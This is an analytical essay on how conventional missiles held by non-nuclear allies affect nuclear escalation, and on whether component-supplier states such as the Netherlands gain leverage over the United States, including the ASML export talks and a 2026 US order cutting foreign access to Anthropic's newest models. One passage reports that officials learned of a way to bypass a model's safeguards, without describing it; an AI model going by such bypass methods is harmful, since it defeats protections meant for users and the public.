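The success of a strike on nuclear forces can depend heavily on finding the targets, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has ten mobile nuclear launchers, and its adversary has a 50 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Then an ally of the adversary, which has no nuclear weapons, contributes drones and radars that raise the chance of destroying each launcher to 80 percent, while the number of warheads stays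 the same. On average two launchers now survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The ally's sensors have made the loss of all ten launchers about a hundred times more likely.

| Situation | Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alone | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| With the ally's sensors | 80% | 2 | 11% |
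| The same, but results depend on the weather | 95% on clear days, 65% on cloudy ones | 2 | 31% |
| The same, but all ten attempts succeed or fail together | 80% | 2 | 80% |

The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. Real launcher crews use the same roads, drills and radios, so an attacker who has worked out how to find one launcher may be able to find them all. Cloud or jamming can also spoil every attempt at once. If half of all days are clear, the average number of survivors is still two, but the chance of destroying all ten is almost three times as high as under independence. The calculation leaves out the defender's reaction. After the first explosion, the crews of the remaining launchers would scatter, hide or fire.

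Even with an 11 percent chance of destroying every launcher, an attacker would face an 89 percent chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. Nikita Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that he had expected the Soviet missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack because even if only a tenth of them survived, they could still hit New York. To have even odds of destroying ten independent launchers, an attacker would need a 93 percent chance of destroying each one. No government would start a war on such odds in peacetime. However, the owner of the launchers cannot see the attacker's estimate, and in a crisis it might assume that the attacker expects to destroy them all.

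### Who has these weapons, and who decides to use them

In 2020, researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California published a set of studies in *The Nonproliferation Review*. They looked at states that have no nuclear weapons, face a nuclear-armed adversary, and have a nuclear-armed ally or partner. Their work included interviews with officials and experts in Poland, Germany, Sweden, Finland, South Korea and Japan about precision strike.

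The six countries were at different stages and wanted different things. South Korea openly wanted the ability to attack and disarm North Korea's nuclear forces. Poland had first spoken of a non-nuclear "strategic deterrent" against Russia. It lowered its ambitions as it recognised how much it relied on NATO for long-range intelligence, but it kept buying missiles. Finland had planned for long-range strike since 2004. Sweden followed after Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014, hoping to "raise the threshold" for an attack on Swedish territory. Germany already had an air-launched cruise missile, the Taurus. Japan had confirmed in 2017, after earlier denials, that it was interested in long-range missiles.

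These weapons have since spread further. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, calls their rapid spread in Europe and Asia the most concrete result of doubts about US extended nuclear deterrence, the promise to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf if necessary, and notes that some governments intend them for counterforce. The analyst Rupert Schulenburg gives a similar explanation in Pacific Forum (2025) and adds that Washington has itself encouraged its allies to become more capable.

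Some analysts want the trend to go further. RUSI's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power* recommends that European middle powers build fast missiles, first of all to suppress Russian ballistic missile defences. Such strikes would presumably also help British and French nuclear missiles get through, which would give a non-nuclear state a part in a nuclear attack. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, argue for conventional counterforce as a way to rely less on nuclear weapons.

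A government that owns missiles can choose independently whether to use them only if it also has the authority to fire and, against anything that moves, up-to-date information about where to aim. South Korea still relied heavily on American surveillance in 2020. The RUSI and James Martin Center project concluded that this made South Korea's missiles less effective but would not stop Seoul from using them. According to War on the Rocks' *South Korea, Conventional Capabilities, and the Future of the Korean Peninsula*, Seoul's strategy is to be able to strike North Korea's nuclear infrastructure and leadership independently of the United States. *South Korea's Three-Axis Defence System* (Shahnawaz, 2025) describes the country's 2024 plans for a Strategic Command that would put pre-emptive strike, missile defence and retaliation under one headquarters.

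Allied intelligence matters much less for fixed targets, because the locations of radars, airbases and ministries are known. An ally that supplies targeting data can therefore restrain a hunt for mobile launchers by withholding it, but has little influence over a strike on an early-warning radar. The claim that states without nuclear weapons decide independently is strongest for some of the targets a nuclear-armed adversary would be most alarmed to lose.

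During the Cold War, nuclear strategists called Britain and France NATO's "second centers of decision" because each could use nuclear weapons whatever Washington preferred. According to Hoell (2026), the reasoning was that an adversary might deter one nuclear-armed ally but not two. A state with conventional missiles but no nuclear weapons is a weaker centre of this kind, since it cannot launch a nuclear war itself but its actions might lead to one.

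### Routes from a conventional strike to nuclear use

The project's framework builds on the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", an idea the economist Thomas Schelling set out in 1958. Neither side wants war, but each may attack because it thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling had two nuclear-armed rivals in mind. The framework adds a third state, without nuclear weapons, which is also tempted to strike first and fears waiting too long. This third state could set off the war that the two nuclear-armed states are trying to avoid, even if both are holding back.

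The clearest example is South Korea, which plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they launch if an attack seems imminent. According to Arms Control Wonk's *ktssming them softly*, North Korea also plans to go first, by using nuclear weapons against US forces in South Korea and Japan early in a war, and its plans require Kim Jong Un to be alive to give the order. Because only one side can go first, either could act on a false alarm. South Korea could strike the launchers, and the surviving crews might fire, or North Korea could launch nuclear weapons when South Korea had not attacked.

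North Korea has tried to ensure that it could still launch a nuclear strike if its leader were killed. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. An article in War on the Rocks calls this an entirely predictable response to South Korea's strategy, and argues that the North can add nuclear weapons more easily than the South can add conventional forces to counter them. South Korean officials see their forces as stabilising. As another article in War on the Rocks explains, they believe North Korean leaders are less likely to use nuclear weapons if they expect everyone involved in the decision to die. That threat works best if North Korea believes the South will act only in retaliation, which is harder to believe when the South also plans to strike pre-emptively.

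A conventional strike by a state without nuclear weapons could also lead to nuclear use if the state it hits misreads its purpose. Blagden (2020), in *Strategic Stability and the Proliferation of Conventional Precision Strike*, imagines Poland hitting a Russian command post to disrupt an invasion. If the post also controls nuclear forces, Russia might mistake the strike for the start of a NATO attack on its nuclear deterrent. Van Hooft expects this risk to grow because many advanced conventional weapons can also carry nuclear warheads and rely on the same command and surveillance networks as nuclear forces.

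The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed how little time a state might have to interpret an attack. Su and colleagues report that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the episode illustrates the danger of misreading an attack but provides no evidence about third parties. A non-nuclear state's missile might be easier to interpret because it could not carry a nuclear warhead, but only if the defender knew who had fired it.

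The alliance can also spread a war. A government that counts on a nuclear-armed protector may take more risks. If it strikes targets inside the adversary's territory, it could draw the protector into a wider war than the protector would have chosen. Blagden notes that this may suit Poland very well, but other NATO members might disagree.

### How Russia and China see allied missiles

Whether these routes are realistic depends partly on how the nuclear-armed adversary sees the weapons. The 2020 project included studies of Russian and Chinese thinking. Russian planners still concentrated on the United States and NATO as a whole and treated neighbouring states' arsenals as a lesser problem. They knew those states lacked surveillance, and Moscow sometimes used the issue for political effect. Yet Russian experts compared the military effects of precision weapons to those of nuclear weapons, and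 officials complained specifically about Poland's extended-range missiles. The armed forces were investing in missile defences, new radars, electronic warfare, decoys and concealment. More recent work reaches similar conclusions. RAND's *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents* finds that Russian military discussions still stress conventional precision strike's role in strategic deterrence, and War on the Rocks describes it as central to Russian thinking on escalation.

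China had more reason to worry than Russia in 2020 because its nuclear arsenal was much smaller. Its experts feared that allied missiles would add to a US-led pre-emptive strike. They were especially concerned about hypersonic missiles, which could serve as a "door kicker", destroying air defences so that larger numbers of ordinary weapons could get through. Beijing often assumed that weapons bought to deal with North Korea were also meant for China, and it was particularly concerned about Japan's debate over long-range strike. China also keeps its conventional and nuclear missiles close together, so an attack on one type could damage the other.

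China's complaint is partly about the regional military balance and its ability to prevent foreign intervention, both of which Chinese officials include in "strategic stability". A Japanese missile that could never reach a Chinese nuclear launcher might upset stability in this broader sense while helping to deter an invasion. Van Hooft observes that China has more than doubled its strategic arsenal in recent years, which should make its retaliation harder to prevent, although he considers the build-up itself a source of instability.

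### Nuclear doctrines and Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers

Several nuclear-armed states have written non-nuclear threats into their published doctrines. Su and colleagues give four examples:

| State | Year | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2017 | Acknowledged that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could potentially cross the nuclear threshold |
| United States | 2018 | Would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" |
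| North Korea | 2022 | Leaves room to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively against an attacker, even one that has none |
| Russia | November 2024 | Covers aggression by a non-nuclear state that has the support of a nuclear-armed one |

The Russian provision closely fits Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and has received arms from the United States, Britain and France. The doctrine also leaves Russian leaders to judge how critical a conventional threat is and how badly an attack has affected important state or military infrastructure. Such provisions may deter attacks, but they describe when a government claims the right to use nuclear weapons, without committing it to use them.

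According to Su and colleagues, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. The best-known operation came in June 2025, seven months after Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) recounts how Ukraine's security services hid short-range attack drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases. Ukraine had a reason to destroy the bombers that was unrelated to nuclear war, because Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but the aircraft Russia lost were also part of its nuclear force.

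AI helped the drones recognise targets and navigate in contested areas. Su and colleagues cite a *Kyiv Post* report that Ukraine trained the software for the June attack at an aviation museum. How much difference AI made is harder to say, because parked bombers and radar stations are stationary targets and Ukraine solved the problem of range by smuggling the drones close to the bases. The strikes did not test whether AI can find mobile missile launchers hidden in forests, as in the toy example.

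These attacks are strong evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear force and may choose to do so. They also show that it does not need expensive missiles. They give less support to the assumption that such strikes lead to nuclear war. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after its strategic bombers and warning radars were hit, so hitting these targets does not automatically lead to nuclear use.

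A few strikes without nuclear retaliation cannot show that the risk is small. If each of five attacks had a 5 percent chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would still be a 77 percent chance that none did. Circumstances also made restraint more likely. Russia has silo-based missiles, mobile launchers and submarines as well as bombers, so it could still retaliate with devastating force. And the attacks came during a long conventional war, with no sign that NATO was about to strike. North Korea has far fewer weapons and a leader who expects to be a target, so it might react differently to the loss of a radar or a command post.

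### Blagden's case that such weapons can prevent wars

The RUSI and James Martin Center project also ran a simulation in London in January 2019, in which government officials and analysts from NATO countries played out a dispute between Poland and a major European power outside the alliance. Escalation was more likely at every decision point when Poland had long-range missiles. Blagden objects that the exercise began with a crisis already under way, so it could not show whether the missiles would have prevented the crisis. He also finds the result unsurprising, since a country needs the means to escalate before it can do so.

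He argues that Polish missiles could deter Russia in two ways. The first is denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail. A fast invasion requires massing forces, overwhelming the defence at a few points and pushing through the gaps before the defender recovers. Long-range missiles can hit the massed forces and the supplies behind them. The second is punishment. In 2016 Poland gained American approval to buy 70 JASSM-ER missiles, which have a reported range of more than 925 kilometres, and Moscow is about 920 kilometres from the nearest Polish territory. Seventy missiles would do far less damage than a nuclear attack. But if Russia were considering whether to extend a limited war in the Baltic states into Poland, the prospect of losing ministries and headquarters in Moscow might outweigh the gains.

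Polish missiles might also make NATO's promises more believable. Allies have always wondered whether an American president would risk an American city to defend a European one. Poland is closer to the danger and has more at stake, so its threat to retaliate is easier to believe, and a Polish strike would make the rest of the alliance more likely to get involved. But their involvement could also turn a small war into a nuclear one. The deterrent works partly because escalation is possible, so it would be inconsistent to count the benefit and ignore the risk.

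The most damaging practical objection, which Blagden raises himself, is that Poland lacks the surveillance to use its missiles well. Denial requires finding moving forces that are trying to hide, and Poland would need American or other allied intelligence to do that, so the missiles would do little to make it less dependent on its allies. Punishment requires much less information, so Russian planners who know about this weakness have reason to conclude that the missiles are meant for Moscow. Poland was planning to buy F-35 fighters, whose sensors would help, but Blagden did not expect them to solve the problem.

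The missiles and the aircraft that carry them also have to survive. If Russia could destroy the aircraft on the ground, it would have a reason to strike early, and Poland would have a reason to launch before that happened. Moving the aircraft to bases in Germany or Britain would protect them but make those bases targets. Blagden worries that such weapons do enough damage to provoke retaliation but not enough to deter the first attack. He concludes that the overall effect is ambiguous and varies from case to case, which seems right. Missiles that can stop an armoured column are more plausibly stabilising than missiles whose main use is to hit the other side's nuclear launchers or leaders.

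### What restraint these states could offer, and at what price

Existing rules do little to address the problem. The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports, but South Korea builds its own missiles. The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems covers those systems, not the conventional weapons that might hit them.

Poland could limit itself to the shorter-range version of its missile, which flies about 370 kilometres and would serve many of the same defensive purposes without threatening Moscow. Outsiders could check this limit to some extent, because the two versions are different products with separate sales records. South Korea could drop pre-emptive attacks on North Korea's leadership from its plans and target the leadership only in retaliation. This would be much harder to verify, since a commander can change a target list in minutes. A promise not to attack early-warning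 radars and nuclear command posts would be just as hard to verify, although a strike on one would at least be visible afterwards. States could also announce exercises and missile tests in advance and publish the size of their arsenals. According to the 2020 study of Russian views, formal arms control was barely possible, but unilateral transparency and direct contact between armed forces could prevent some misunderstandings.

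A government that accepted such limits would be giving up part of its defence and would want something in return. Its ally could offer it a role in planning. According to van Hooft, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group already gives European members insight into American nuclear planning and a chance to be consulted on targets. A similar arrangement for conventional strikes could require members to consult before attacking anything connected with an adversary's nuclear forces, and in exchange the ally might guarantee access to satellite intelligence. France could be another partner. In March 2026 President Macron announced plans to combine French nuclear forces with conventional precision strike and to coordinate with several allies through exercises.

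The United States has few ways to impose restraint without offering something in return. It can refuse to sell a missile, but South Korea's own programme shows that a rich and worried country can build one itself. It could threaten to end the alliance, but Blagden doubts that anyone would believe the threat, because the alliance serves American interests too. Van Hooft adds that some of these weapons may reduce the desire for nuclear ones, which is a reason to tolerate them. But they could also shorten the path to a bomb, since a country with accurate long-range missiles would already have much of the delivery system.

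Adversaries would have to contribute as well. Blagden suggested in 2020 that NATO could balance Polish missiles by withdrawing its 2008 promise of eventual membership to Ukraine and Georgia. Those two countries would have lost the most from that concession, although neither was part of the bargain. Russia, China and North Korea could make a concession that takes nothing from third parties by separating their nuclear command posts and launchers from conventional ones. A Polish or South Korean commander could then attack an invading army's headquarters with less risk of hitting part of a nuclear deterrent by mistake. The nuclear-armed state would have to give up some of the protection it gets from mixing the two and reveal enough about its forces for the other side to know which targets to avoid.

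## How much leverage component-making states have

A supplier state has leverage when it can change a possessor's decision by granting or withholding a component. Making an important component is not enough. Suppose a country makes the only engine that fits its neighbour's missiles, and threatens to stop deliveries unless the neighbour cancels a deployment. The supplier has leverage if the neighbour cancels, but not if the neighbour finds another engine or threatens the supplier until deliveries resume.

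Four conditions have to hold:

1. The part is hard to replace in the time that matters.
2. The supplier's own government controls whether the part ships, and no other government can overrule it.
3. The possessor believes that the supplier would carry out the threat, even at the cost of its own sales.
4. The possessor cannot hurt the supplier more than the supplier can hurt the possessor.

Discussions of supply chains tend to focus on how hard a part is to replace, perhaps because market shares are easy to look up. Predicting whether a government would carry out a threat is much harder.

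Suppliers also refuse goods to states that want a dangerous capability, often because a possessor has asked them to. Such a refusal shows that the supplier has power over the buyer, but not that it has power over the possessor.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They observed that most traffic in global networks for money, data and goods passes through a few hubs, because everyone gains by connecting where others are already connected. A government with authority over a hub can monitor traffic through it or cut an adversary off, but only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms running the hub.

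The country where a hub is located does not always control it. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, is based in Belgium. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union objected. SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks, because the United States could have punished the company and the banks that own it.

*The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) describes how governments have come to see the world economy as a set of chokepoints to seize or deny to rivals. Farrell argues that this produces a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel threatened, and they respond in kind. A government that acquires a chokepoint for defence may therefore become less safe. He thinks the European Union is badly placed for this contest because it divides authority between Brussels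 and its member states.

### Suppliers, buyers and thwarters in the nuclear market

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete freely, and that only great powers can stop the competition. In her theory, suppliers sell reactors, nuclear materials, know-how, and plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Some buyers want these for weapons. Great powers act as "thwarters" when they try to prevent the sales most useful for making a bomb.

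Competition reduces suppliers' leverage. A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose from 210 groups. Each seller knows that the buyer has alternatives, so it lowers its price, improves its equipment or relaxes its conditions. A seller that insists on strict inspections risks losing the order to one that does not.

Thwarters can end the bidding by organising suppliers into a cartel whose members all refuse the same sales and demand the same safeguards. That requires the great powers to cooperate. Gheorghe expects this to be easiest when there is only one great power, and hardest when there are several in intense competition.

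To test the theory, she used documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages to identify who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She then compared the growth of the market with the growth in the number of nuclear-armed states.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
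| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa disarmed | 0.4 |

The pattern fits, but ten cases in three periods are not enough to separate the cartel's effect from that of other changes. The NPT came into force in 1970, for example, and American alliances gave several capable states a reason not to build weapons. Montgomery's work on Soviet help to China also suggests that some foreign assistance saved its recipient little time. Gheorghe's case studies are better evidence because they show buyers and suppliers bargaining.

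India bargained successfully in the 1950s by letting nuclear suppliers know they had competitors. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 just as the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then volunteered details of what the Soviet Union could offer. They also let Britain know that other governments were interested, and obtained a better reactor design on better terms than France had proposed. Eventually a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology gave India the plutonium for its 1974 test. Any supplier could have refused, but each expected a competitor to take the order.

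South Korea tried to buy nuclear technology when suppliers were becoming less willing to sell it. After the Nixon administration began reducing American forces abroad, President Park Chung-hee sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French plant, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

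Canada had no nuclear weapons, but its threat helped change South Korea's plans. However, Canada was threatening a buyer and had the support of the United States, South Korea's military protector. Gheorghe argues that minor powers cannot be thwarters because they lack the economic and military means to limit competition. The Korean case is consistent with this, since Canada's refusal would have achieved much less if France had gone ahead with its sale.

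### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the sale to Brazil

Seven governments held the first meeting of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group in London in April 1975. Four of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) had nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and Canada were included, despite having none, because a rule on nuclear exports would have little effect if advanced industrial countries outside it could make the same sales.

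Two of the seven, France and West Germany, opposed joining and agreed only under pressure from Washington and Moscow, according to Gheorghe. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them. But the members did not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities until after the Cold War, partly because France and West Germany resisted.

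In June 1975, two months after the first London meeting, West Germany agreed to sell up to eight power reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which had not joined the NPT. West Germany shared its centrifuge technology with Britain and the Netherlands through their joint company, Urenco, and could not sell it alone, so the enrichment plant was to use an unproven nozzle process. The Ford administration objected, and President Carter tried again in 1977 to stop the transfer of the enrichment and reprocessing plants. West Germany kept the contract but announced that year that it would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants.

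West Germany depended on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee, so the United States could easily have done it more harm than it could do in return. Yet Washington did not force it to cancel the sale. One reason may be that Bonn only had to go ahead, without threatening anyone, while Washington would have had to damage an important alliance to stop it.

The deal did little for Brazil's nuclear ambitions. Over the next forty years Brazil completed one of the eight reactors, and the nozzle process never became commercially useful. Brazil's navy later built its own centrifuges. The sale mattered more because it showed that a supplier without nuclear weapons could undercut an export policy that nuclear-armed states wanted.

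### Why one leak can defeat a denial

Denying a technology to a buyer is a weakest-link problem, meaning that the result depends on the least reliable supplier. In a toy example with invented numbers, several suppliers can each provide everything a buyer needs, so one sale defeats the denial. Each supplier refuses to sell with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that all refuse is 0.95³, or 86 percent. With 15, it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent.

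| Number of suppliers | Each holds firm 95% of the time | Each holds firm 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 70% | 93% |
| 15 | 46% | 86% |

Fifteen suppliers acting independently, each 99 percent likely to refuse a dangerous sale, are about as likely to all refuse as three suppliers who are each 95 percent likely to do so. This is a good argument for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's practice of having members tell each other which exports they have refused.

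Real suppliers do not decide independently. They follow common guidelines and respond to the same pressure from great powers, so they tend to refuse or agree to sell together. If each of the 15 refused 95 percent of the time and all always made the same choice, denial would succeed 95 percent of the time. Getting parts from one supplier is also not always enough, as Libya found with the centrifuge parts it bought from A.Q. Khan.

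A supplier with many competitors can still have influence. One supplier among 15 cannot deny a buyer anything on its own, but it can undo the other 14's refusal by selling, so they need its cooperation. West Germany could undermine other suppliers' refusals in this way in 1975, but it could not have changed American policy by refusing to sell nuclear equipment to the United States, which could make its own.

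### The lithography talks of 2022 to 2024

ASML is much closer to being irreplaceable because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It has never shipped one to China, and the recent disputes concern its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most capable of these, immersion machines, can produce chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, and ASML's only competitor in making them is Nikon of Japan.

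In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan used the American and Dutch talks over ASML's immersion lithography machines to test whether a chokepoint gives a country leverage. He interviewed senior former officials from both governments and coded their answers. ASML is what social scientists call a "most likely" case. If controlling it does not give the Dutch government influence over Washington, a weaker chokepoint probably won't give another country leverage.

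| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States controls 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises immersion machines with the Dutch prime minister, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines |
| July 2023 | Japanese controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment take effect |
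| October 2023 | The United States applies its own rules to less precise Dutch immersion machines |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences that had let ASML keep shipping to China |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts the American limits, and the overlapping US rule no longer applies |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its control over machines re-exported from third countries |

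US export law can cover a machine that a Dutch company assembles in the Netherlands. Normally, American rules apply to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 the US government cut that threshold to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced chip plants, so a single controlled American part was enough. The foreign direct product rule also covers foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

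ASML cannot easily escape either rule, because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, another in San Jose develops inspection tools, and the company makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. A former US official described the foreign direct product rule to Dylan as a "pistol on the table". The Dutch government therefore shares authority over ASML with Washington.

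There is some evidence of Dutch leverage. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, and a senior US official publicly called them a "down payment" meant to show allies that the United States would bear costs too. The Dutch also got time, issuing licences in September 2023 that allowed shipments until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act.

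Dylan finds this evidence weaker than it looks. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and it had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls with the Dutch government in advance. When American officials learned how much ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch government revoked licences. The volume had also surprised Dutch ministers, which suggests they did not closely control the company whose machines were supposed to give them leverage.

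American officials had the legal means to impose their rules from the start but chose not to for about a year. Most attributed this to the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies, and some feared that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The study's most telling result is that no former US official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation. Dylan concludes that ASML by itself gave the Netherlands little leverage.

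These are recollections of one negotiation, from people who knew how it had ended. Former American officials might also prefer to remember their restraint as generosity. The Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so we cannot tell from this case how Washington would have reacted if they had. We can tell that Washington did not take the possibility seriously enough to plan around it, probably because withholding them would have damaged ASML badly and the United States could have responded through finance or security as well as trade.

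Dylan gives too little weight to the worry that allies will remove American parts. Each time Washington uses an American component to overrule an ally, foreign firms have another reason to stop using that component. This slowly gives allies leverage without their having to make a threat.

### The MATCH Act

Most of the lost sales were still to come when the 2024 controls took effect, and China bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold that year. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go much further. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

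The proposed MATCH Act covers more DUV machines than existing rules and would limit the maintenance of those already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the restrictions would push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but withholding a part does give the buyer a reason to replace it, which can reduce the supplier's leverage.

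The Dutch government has used diplomacy to oppose the act. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that his main priority was to get the act removed from the annual US defence bill, where its inclusion had made it more likely to pass. He also sought support from other European governments. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

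IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that the bill might be delayed until the next year, and that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the bill was too broad and needed amending first, though he still expected enough support in Congress for tighter limits on China. A delay would help the Netherlands, but it would be weak evidence of Dutch leverage, because a senator can think a bill is too broad without worrying about losing access to Dutch machines.

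Farrell also warns that if ASML stops selling DUV machines to China, Beijing might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals. The Netherlands could then suffer for a decision that Washington made.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Supplier states may care less about selling to China than about their own access to frontier AI. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take that access away. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had recently offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. On 9 June it released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, it received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow 2026) attributes the order to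 the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

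The order made no exception for America's allies, even those whose firms help make the chips that such models run on, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The government later lifted the restriction, but there is no public evidence that a supplier state brought this about by threatening to withhold anything. American customers had also lost access, which gave the government its own reason to lift it.

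An American order can disable an AI model within hours, whereas if the Netherlands stopped deliveries of EUV machines, chip production would fall only much later. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would work faster, but many of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so other supplier states would be among the first affected.

The episode was short and tested only whether chokepoints deter a sudden order. It does not show whether suppliers could bargain for access during a longer restriction, when shortages would have time to matter.

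### Carnegie and Brookings on chokepoint strategies

Two American think tanks drew different lessons from the same events. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), makes the case for chokepoints. "Middle powers" here means countries other than the United States and China with considerable wealth or technical capacity. Their best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems lead cheap alternatives such as open-weight models.

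Those two variables produce four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies have systems that nobody can copy, export controls keep China behind, and security agencies restrict who may use the best models. An ally's best hope may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut that ally off. The other scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations. According to the Carnegie paper, chokepoints are useful in almost all of these futures and most valuable in the most dangerous ones.

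Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual, since Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, optics, materials and memory that American companies need. But it warns that these positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would invite a confrontation. Washington could attach conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage cooperation among its allies. Conditions on chips could affect Japan, whose main industrial AI project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings would prefer allies to make mutual dependence visible as a reason for restraint on all sides, and to build alternatives through joint purchasing. Some of this would happen within Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative.

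The two positions are closer than they sound, because a country has to hold a chokepoint before it can be a reason for restraint, and the Carnegie paper supports holding one mainly to discourage a cut-off. They differ over whether an ally should ever threaten to use it. Dylan's findings favour Brookings, since the Dutch had the best chokepoint available and a threat would have harmed them more than it harmed the United States. But the findings come from a period when the United States valued its alliances and was not restricting allies' access to AI. In Chokepoint World, an ally might have so much to lose that a threat becomes believable even if carrying it out would do the ally great harm.

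Joining forces would help suppliers of different components in one respect, because a single refusal is enough to disrupt production. A chipmaker needs Dutch lithography machines, German mirrors and South Korean memory, so their suppliers avoid the weakest-link problem that sellers of the same product face. As another toy example, suppose four such suppliers would each carry out a threat with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. In reality their choices would be linked, because all four would fear American retaliation, and Washington could offer one of them better terms to break up the group. Carrying out a threat would also hurt other members of the group, since memory makers buy ASML's machines.

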